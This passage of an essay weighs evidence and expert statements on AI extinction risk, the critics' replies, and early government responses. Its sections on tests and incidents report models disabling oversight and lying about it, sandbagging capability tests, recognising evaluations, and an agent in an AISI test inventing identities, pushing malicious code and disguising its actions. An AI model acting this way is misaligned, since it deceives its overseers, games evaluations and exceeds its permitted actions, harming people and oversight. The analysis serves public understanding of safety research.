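After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead an assessment of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. According to the UK government (2025), Britain will keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term home for it.

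The often-quoted figure of more than 100 experts includes everyone who guided the work. Just over thirty people wrote the 2026 edition, including Rose Hadshar, whose review of the evidence found it inconclusive, and Sayash Kapoor, who thinks governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk. Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Hinton, Russell and Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey. The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety had reasons to leave such critics out, but here the critics could object to a draft before it was final.

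Outside specialists first reviewed early drafts on their own subjects. The writers then sent a combined draft to the senior advisers, to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and to representatives of companies and civil society. The countries named in the report include China but not the United States. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, reviewed the draft, which dealt partly with their own products.

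The report received far more scrutiny than two or three anonymous referees provide, and from people with opposing interests. But a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its authors have answered the referees, while nobody outside this report's writing team could insist on a change. Bengio and colleagues say they considered the comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government. Nobody signs it, so a politician who says that a hundred experts endorse a particular sentence in it is mistaken. The report summarizes published research, and readers should judge its claims by the studies it cites.

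### How the report treats disagreement and loss of control

The rules on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page require the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite work on both sides and trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. They don't say how many experts hold each view, so readers have to go back to the surveys for those numbers.

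The report says that some experts believe extinction is possible, but it does not make that claim itself. It assesses three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system would need the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

Laboratory tests have produced simple versions of the relevant behaviour. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would restrict their deployment. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and none could work alone long enough to carry out a complex plan. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems show early signs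 of the capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They add that there is too little evidence to tell whether today's behaviour would grow into that risk.

Careful reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same question. Bengio's team writes that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and treats this as situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against models having it. Much of the difference is probably due to their standards. Uuk and colleagues marked a study down if it did not cover all of situational awareness, while Bengio's team counted recognising a test as an example of it.

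The report's February judgment about what AI agents could not yet do was also doubtful by the autumn, because by its own figures the length of task they could complete had been doubling about every seven months. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out in 2024 that relying on peer-reviewed research supports scientific rigour but excludes the newest information, which companies hold privately.

### Singapore's research agenda and the UN panel's assessment

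*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is an agreement about what scientists should study. It came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. Its writers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and revised the text several times as participants commented on it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, repeated the process after a second meeting in May 2026. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. In both years, the reviewers were largely the participants themselves.

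People can agree on research priorities without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A scientist who thinks AI will never escape control can still want better ways to test whether it might, if only to reassure others. This probably helps explain why rival companies and countries could agree on the text.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes some judgments about risk, for instance that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. It is more cautious about loss of control, and calls the assessment of that risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". It treats experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown as early evidence about particular capabilities, and says they do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The Shanghai statement would have been better with a similar caveat.

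The UN's scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses AI's risks and benefits. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and its chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the red lines call. Its job is to document where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. In the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members warn that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They write that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The executive summary does not mention extinction.

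The members of the UN's AI panel describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous", and none of them has to endorse every point. The panel may consult outside experts informally, according to the United Nations, but it has little time for anything more elaborate because it must report every year. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six to seven years over each assessment, which allows extensive review of drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The AI panel can also publish short briefs between reports, with even less scrutiny. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

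A week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report left unclear how the panel secures and demonstrates its independence. The objection is serious because independence is much of what the panel can offer that companies cannot.

| Document | Purpose | Who could comment before publication | What it concludes about the most severe risks |
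|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper, 2024 | Argue for research and rules | The journal; the authors give no details | Loss of control could end in extinction |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Assess evidence | Specialists, government nominees, companies, civil society | Current systems cannot cause loss of control; experts disagree about extinction |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Set research priorities | Steering committee and participants | Tests show particular capabilities, not full loss of control |
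| UN preliminary report, 2026 | Assess opportunities and risks | The panel, which may consult outsiders informally | Reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI are lacking |

These four documents have overlapping contributors and sources. Bengio is the first author of the *Science* paper, leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore Consensus steering committee. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, is the last author of the *Science* paper and advised Bengio on planning the International AI Safety Report, from which the Singapore writers took much of their material. Two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to that report. The documents' agreement that control methods are inadequate mostly reflects overlapping groups reading the same studies, so the studies matter more than the agreement.

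### What tests and incidents have shown

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In 2025, researchers read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 produced during tests and found a case in which the model noted that the task might be a test and considered performing badly on purpose in order to be deployed. In 2026, the evaluator Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, which mentioned being tested so often that Apollo decided its tests could not reliably show whether the model was aligned. Anthropic published that result itself, without journal peer review, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus then cited it.

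A model that recognises a test may still behave as it always does, so recognition alone doesn't show that it is hiding a dangerous goal. The finding mainly weakens reassuring results, since good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere. It also weakens some alarming results, since treating the situation as fictional may lead a model to behave badly.

As of 2025, self-copying was further from being a practical danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave two models a series of tasks that an AI system would need to complete to spread by itself, and their performance was uneven. Bengio and colleagues concluded that models could not reliably complete key steps, such as passing an identity check to rent cloud computers. Even if a model completed every step, its copies would have to survive people's efforts to find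 and delete them, which these tests did not measure.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

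In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

By these figures, agents took such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about a fifth. That rate isn't reliable even for this challenge, because the runs influenced one another: one agent left accounts and instructions on the software platform GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and went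 beyond the limits anyway, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

When AISI published the report, it could not tell when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed that it was in a fictional test. The results of the analysis up to then were mixed, so play-acting may still explain at least some of the behaviour.

AISI investigated its own mistake, which is a reason for caution about its account. It planned an independent review by METR, another organisation that evaluates AI models, but the two were still discussing the scope when AISI published its findings. The incident report is not peer-reviewed, but GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service.

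The incident still falls far short of extinction. The agent was trying to solve the problem AISI had set, and there is no sign that it was pursuing lasting power. It did not try to break out of its isolated environment, unlike the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. A fatal loss of control would require a system that people could not switch off and that could kill everyone, and the incident is not evidence of either.

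Mythos 5 tried, without permission, to gain other people's trust and access to their software as a means to an end. This fills part of a gap that Hadshar found in 2023, when there was no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Theorists had long predicted that capable systems would do this kind of thing, though on a much larger scale.

### How far this evidence can move an estimate

Such results can change how likely the argument seems without settling whether it is true, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Hadshar's version begins with three steps: AI becomes capable enough, some systems have goals that differ from ours, and some of those seek power. Suppose a reader gives each step a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all three is then 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. If new evidence raises each step to 90 percent, the chance of all three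 rises to 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

The chance of extinction also depends on whether people can then stop the system or recover from the damage. A reader who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they fail and everyone dies should raise their estimate of extinction from about 6 percent to 36 percent. A reader who puts that chance at 1 percent should go from about 0.1 percent to 0.7 percent. Both estimates rise nearly sixfold but remain fifty times apart. The tests and incidents described above would not bring them closer, because none measured how well humanity would cope.

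### Whether the demand for reviewed proof is met

The International AI Safety Report meets a reasonable version of the demand for peer-reviewed proof. It cites evidence that AI systems can deceive their testers and undermine oversight under some conditions, and that nobody can yet guarantee they will behave well. Critics had a chance to challenge this evidence. It is therefore wrong to say that there is no scientific evidence for any part of the argument for AI extinction risk.

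No document meets the demand for reviewed proof that AI is likely to cause extinction. The *Science* paper contains the most direct claim, but it says only that extinction could happen and gives no reference. More review would not have changed that, because the evidence doesn't exist.

Proof of extinction should not be a condition for every rule, because different rules need different evidence. A requirement to monitor AI agents during dangerous tests needs evidence that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, which AISI has provided. A worldwide halt to development needs much more, including some reason to think that people could not contain a system that went wrong. Sceptics can fairly insist on that reason, and supporters of a halt will have to rely partly on forecasts to provide it.

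Peer review is also a poor guide to which of these documents deserves more trust. AISI's incident report did not go through a journal, but it is better evidence of what Mythos 5 did than the *Science* paper is of what AI will eventually do to humanity, because AISI has records of the runs and other people saw the fake accounts and the malicious code. If METR completes its review and AISI opens those records to other researchers, that would do more to answer a careful sceptic than another consensus paper would.

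## How critics dismissed the statements, and the replies

Critics raised most of their objections to the extinction statement within a week of its publication, when nobody had incident records like AISI's to argue about. Many critics were still raising them in the autumn of 2026.

### Names without a mechanism

Sarah Myers West, managing director of a non-profit that studies the AI industry, called much of the talk about extinction "more rhetoric than grounded analysis", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, dismissed the statement as "a 'look at me' by software people", according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

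The science writer Philip Ball made the case more fully after the warnings of September 2026. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he objects to people who cite Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize as if it settled the matter. Hinton also makes claims about AI and consciousness that dismay cognitive scientists, so a prize for one kind of work is weak evidence that a laureate is right about another. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent seemed to Ball "plucked out of thin air". Ball is consistent in giving no more credit to Demis Hassabis, another laureate, for forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

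Critics are right that the 22-word statement gives no reasons, but they are wrong to treat its signatories as having none. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio described a mechanism for the risk in *Science* a year after signing, and Hadshar had already broken the argument into steps that anyone can challenge separately.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, attacks the weakest of those steps. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) asks readers to suppose that machines are superintelligent, want to take over the world and cannot be unplugged. He argues that someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human, and he has never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication". He thinks the best attempt is a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing.

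A common reply is that nobody needs to know a chess program's moves to expect it to win. That is a good answer to people who demand a detailed account of how extinction would happen, but a chess program is built to win at chess. Marcus wants an explanation of why killing everyone would serve a future AI system's aims, or happen as a side effect of them. The *Science* paper gives no reference for this step either, so his objection holds against anyone who presents extinction as the established result of losing control. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that people could lose control.

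Critics also give numbers without explaining them. In December 2023 Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, an AI laboratory at Google, told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing extinction over a century was roughly one in 10 million. That much confidence would require a better theory of how AI will develop than anyone has.

### Eminent researchers who disagree

Ng and Yann LeCun are the dissenters whom sceptics cite most. In June 2023, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). A week after the extinction statement appeared, Ng replied in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk?*, that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction". If two people who helped to build the field can see no path to extinction,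 the statement's organisers may have created an appearance of agreement by collecting people who already agreed.

LeCun's and Ng's dissent disproves the claim that all serious experts are worried, and it is one reason the field fails Miller's test for a consensus. But their eminence is no better proof that AI is safe than Hinton's is that it is dangerous.

Ng had a better argument than an appeal to eminence. He quoted Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, who believed that a large, quiet majority of the field was busy building useful software and did not share the views of the loud people who talk about extinction. A letter cannot test that claim, because quiet people don't sign, but a survey can. AI Impacts' survey of October 2023 found that such worries were common, and a further round in 2024 reached 1,580 researchers. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*,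 reports that over half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment caused by AI, and that 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. Manning was probably right that most researchers do not expect a catastrophe, but a great many of the quiet ones seem not to rule it out.

Ng also endorsed Marc Andreessen's point that new technologies regularly set off panics. People once feared that elevators would cause brain fever and that recorded sound would harm babies. These examples come from a website that collects false alarms, so it leaves out the alarms that proved correct, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Ng conceded that the fear of AI was more intense than earlier panics and, unlike them, had the support of prominent scientists.

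Ng ended the letter by promising to keep an open mind and to interview people who might explain the danger to him, "especially given the high regard" he had for some of those who believed in it. He remained unconvinced, but the signatures led him to look into the question, which is a reasonable result for a list of respected colleagues.

### Letters against letters

Other critics collected signatures of their own. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, the British Computer Society (BCS), Britain's professional body for information technology, began inviting people to sign an open letter against "AI doom". It begins "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". The signatories expect AI to transform life for the better if people make the right decisions about it, and ask for professional standards, a code of conduct and properly funded regulation.

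According to BCS's *The future of AI*, 1,374 people had signed by 14 July, nearly four times as many as had signed the extinction statement on its first day. The published list is a selection of signatories who agreed to be named. It includes some long-standing AI researchers, including Alan Bundy of Edinburgh, as well as consultants, company directors, a journalist and a professor of interactive art. BCS had around 70,000 members, so even if every signatory was a member, about 98 percent of members had not signed. Some of them may never have opened the email, so the number who disagreed is unknown.

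The BCS signatories denied the threat outright without citing any evidence, a bolder factual claim than the one they were answering. Their reasons for signing varied. In the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, Richard Carter, who founded a cybersecurity business, called the threat "too far-fetched", while Hema Purohit, who works on digital health for BCS, gave the need for testing and governance as a motive. Someone who thought extinction possible but remote could have shared Purohit's motive.

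Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, could also be suspected of self-interest. He wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, and a professional body like BCS stands to gain from licensing, but that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

The second counter-letter, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, appeared in October 2023 with 1,821 signatures. It opposed the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" of the most capable models can protect society. The signatories acknowledge that people can abuse openly available models, but believe that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They borrow the extinction statement's language when they write that openness "needs to be a global priority".

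The Mozilla-hosted statement does not deny that AI could cause extinction, though people often count it as a rebuttal because LeCun and Ng signed it. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, and Bruce Schneier signed both it and the extinction statement. Schneier signed the Mozilla-hosted statement less than five months after deciding that he should learn not to sign group statements. Maria Ressa, who later announced the red lines call, signed the Mozilla-hosted statement too. The three did not have to change their minds, because a person can fear both AI and its control by a few companies.

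The openness statement has the same gaps as the letters that worried its signatories. Its signatories assert that "time and time again" scrutiny has made technology safer, but they give no references. The claim is plausible for ordinary software, because anyone who finds a flaw can publish a correction, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Several signatories also had a commercial interest in the conclusion. They included three people from the French developer Mistral and staff of Meta, both of which released open models, and an investor at Andreessen's firm.

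Both counter-letters are evidence that scepticism and support for open models are not fringe positions. Using them to show that AI is safe repeats the mistake that critics found in the extinction statement, since 1,374 signatures are no more proof than 350 if neither list comes with data. Parmar went too far when he said that the letter showed what "the tech community" believed, much as the Center for AI Safety had in its press release.

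### Whether the warnings are advertising

Journalists suggested that Sam Altman had a commercial motive soon after he signed the extinction statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), published the same day, repeated columnist Brian Merchant's argument from March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" serves a marketing strategy for someone in Altman's position. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque. He recalled that social media companies had asked for regulation and had then gained a say when governments wrote it. A researcher writing for The Conversation the next day also saw commercial incentives to manufacture fear.

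Critics suspect two separate motives. One is advertising, since a product powerful enough to end civilisation would seem worth buying or investing in. The other is that large companies want strict rules because small competitors cannot afford to follow them. Ng told the Senate forum that big companies hyped fear to "pull up the ladder". Both suspicions fit the statement fairly well, because it implied that the technology was powerful and required no sacrifice from the chief executives who signed it.

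However, they fit only some of the people who signed it. Of the first 50 people the Center for AI Safety lists, 20 gave a post at a company that develops AI, 18 of them as founders or executives. Another 22 gave only an academic post, and the remaining eight include politicians, heads of non-profits and Bill Gates.

| First fifty signatories, by the post they gave | Listed as AI scientists | Listed as other notable figures | Total |
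|---|---|---|---|
| Company that develops AI | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| University or academy only | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Other | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Excluding every company employee therefore removes 20 names and leaves Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Barto and eleven other academic AI scientists. Some academics also have industry ties, and one of the eleven, Anca Dragan, later joined Google DeepMind. But Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak more freely, so it is hard to see a commercial motive in his case.

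Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes this argument about the whole field, since the researchers in the 2024 survey were mostly academics with no company affiliation. He adds that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is decent evidence that they did not invent the fear for commercial reasons, but a sincere belief can still be good for business, and executives can choose when to express it.

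On Kantrowitz's own podcast in July 2025, Dario Amodei angrily denied that he wanted to control the industry (Fortune, 2025). Amodei would be expected to deny the charge whether or not it was true, so the reaction to Hubinger's post in September 2026 is more informative. Axios reported that some people took the post for fear marketing and others for a communications blunder. Observers who cannot agree whether a remark helps or harms a company should not be confident that the company planned it.

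LeCun, who himself dismisses the extinction risk, has supplied the best argument against the theory that warnings about it are marketing. In May 2026, discussing forecasts of mass unemployment, he advised the public to ignore chief executives, who he said had a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). In October he said that telling people AI could kill them all was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, because an employer may well pay for a system that can replace half the staff, but few customers want one that might kill them.

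Later events also weaken the theory that the companies meant the 2023 statement to bring about regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in November 2026 that he used to favour narrow technical rules but that the companies had blocked them for years. He now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. The companies may have wanted only rules of their own design, which is a more modest and more believable charge. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, since he was a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours before he spoke.

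Some critics now focus on the effect of the warnings rather than the motive behind them. Marcus accepts that the insiders are sincere but thinks a decade of talk about doom has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders' warnings amount to a claim that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the investment more simply, arguing that ChatGPT impressed investors and that their money then increased concern about the risks.

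The warnings may be true even if they attract investors. Knowing who profits from them reveals little about whether AI is dangerous, especially as there is money on both sides. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI, to keep it unregulated. The marketing objection is a good reason not to count Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as independent witnesses, but it doesn't apply to the other signatories.

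### People who keep building what they fear

Another complaint about the same executives is that their conduct contradicts their signatures. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* made this complaint about the extinction statement and asked how so many clever people had overlooked the obvious question. The argument is that anyone who truly believed a product might kill everyone would surely stop making it.

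In 2025, LeCun called Amodei a "doomer" who keeps working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. LeCun could think of only two explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a superiority complex and thought only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI (The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*).

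The usual reply is that competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, an obstacle that *Pacing the Frontier* described. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of a company believes the race between its rivals carries a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that the company's presence in the race lowers this to 9 percent because it does better safety research and shares the results. Someone who believes this would expect the danger to rise if the company stopped, and so could sincerely fear the risk and still keep building.

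But this argument works only if the company's presence lowers the risk by that one percentage point. If it makes rivals hurry and raises the chance to 11 percent, the same belief requires the company to stop. Nobody has measured the effect, and the person estimating it has a fortune and a career that depend on the answer. The head of every leading laboratory can also claim to be the careful one, and they cannot all be right. LeCun's second explanation is therefore more perceptive than his first. Coxon, who had no wish to play down the risk, made much the same complaint about Anthropic.

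The executives' behaviour doesn't show that they are lying, though it does give outsiders a reason to doubt their judgment about their own role. They may still be right about the risk, as a doctor who smokes may be right about lung cancer. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, doubts the industry's commitment to restraint, and the way to answer him is to accept limits that also bind competitors. The charge applies only to people who build AI, and Russell and most of the other academics on the list do not run companies they could close.

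### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Three researchers replied to the statement the day after its publication. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they accepted that recent advances had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would wipe out humanity. But they were not convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority, because other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. *Nature*'s editors were harsher a month later. According to *Big bang, low bar*, they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such narratives fearmongering.

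The linguist Emily Bender has argued for years that doomsaying distracts from harms such as discrimination, surveillance, data theft and the exploitation of workers. Ng added that technology companies might welcome the distraction, because the time regulators spend on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons leaves them less for privacy or competition law, which would cost the companies money.

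In its press release, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it was crucial to address the harms people already suffer from AI, but the press release is not evidence that anyone did so. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives a more useful reply by separating the objection into three claims. If talk of extinction distracts people by raising investment, then investment must have grown, the talk must have caused the growth, and the growth must have drawn attention away from present harms. Critics have mostly assumed the second and third claims.

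Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a simple version of the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the survey platform Prolific, balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

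Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. The fourth group read nothing. All participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

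People who read the alarming headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The changes, compared with the group that read nothing, were as follows.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P |
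|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Six of the seven changes are increases, but only the first is statistically convincing. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

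The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If it were real, it would matter, because it is larger than the rise of 0.31 in AI's perceived capability of causing a catastrophe on the ten-point scale. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was bigger and had participants rate every statement instead of one from each category. That experiment included no Britons, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain, but chance is the more likely explanation.

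These results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs. They tell us much less about Ng's version, because participants could rate every danger highly at once, while a parliamentary committee has limited time for bills. Participants also read only five headlines and answered straight away, whereas the public has now had more than three years of such news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open questions about official agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Researchers could study these by comparing the committee hours, grants and enforcement actions devoted to present harms before and after May 2023. Until someone does, it is reasonable to suspect that extinction crowds out other business in institutions, although that claim does not describe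 the public well.

### The critics after 2026

Ng's view has not changed since 2023. He told Bloomberg TV in September that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reported that The Next Web had looked into the wave of posts after Coxon's resignation and found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination. Bender has not changed her view either. In May she told the BBC that the companies' alarms belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

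Other critics concede part of the case. Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and Marcus sees good reason to believe that people at some of the companies are sincere. Marcus also expects machines to become superintelligent eventually. Neither accepts that extinction is a serious prospect in the next few years, but both want action on harms AI is already causing. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, likewise separates AI safety from AI doom in his November 2026 essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* A month earlier, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) had called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable.

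The two sides agree on most of the facts about the incidents of 2026. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about them. He thinks the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that better engineering would have prevented all of the incidents. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Ball cites, points out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and mistakenly left the model a route to the internet.

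Both are right about the security. But nobody asked the agent in AISI's test to invent identities and press a stranger to approve malicious code, so LeCun's account of obedient machines is incomplete. OpenAI's failure to take easy precautions, despite its resources, is also only partly reassuring, because people who fear a loss of control have long thought that human carelessness would be one of its causes.

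LeCun, who now has his own AI company, AMI Labs, has at least made a testable claim. If leaky containment is the whole problem, the incidents should stop once competent engineers have sealed the test environments. If models still escape from environments that independent security experts had judged sound, his explanation will have failed, and he will need a better reason for being unconcerned.

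## How lawmakers and governments treated the statements

Politicians had bills to vote on long before anyone could test LeCun's explanation. Some cited the experts who had signed warnings, some asked for data, and a few did both.

### Brussels and Bletchley Park

Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read out the whole extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", offered no other evidence that AI might cause extinction, and did not mention that some experts disagreed. She then urged the European Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly and proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC.

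The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have inspired it. The statement may have encouraged the idea of a panel, but von der Leyen's speech doesn't show that. She also announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups for training models, which suggests that she did not take the warning as a reason to slow down.

British officials, too, had taken an interest before the extinction statement appeared. Six days earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. About a week after the statement, he announced the summit held at Bletchley Park that November. In a speech just before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement, told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and acknowledged, as von der Leyen had not, that some experts think AI will never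 cause extinction. He argued that leaders still had to act when so many of the technology's own developers were giving the warning, which is nearly the full argument from expert judgment.

The United States, China and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and Britain commissioned and paid for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence. Sunak's speech shows that the extinction statement, which had no references, was among his reasons for acting, but not that he would have done less without it.

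### How California's legislators used the names

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any existing model had used. The first version required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably exclude a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage with a cyberattack. Those that could not had to take precautions, including being able to shut the model down. This put the burden of proof on companies, much as the scientists in Venice would propose that September. Amendments in June dropped the certification requirement but kept a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

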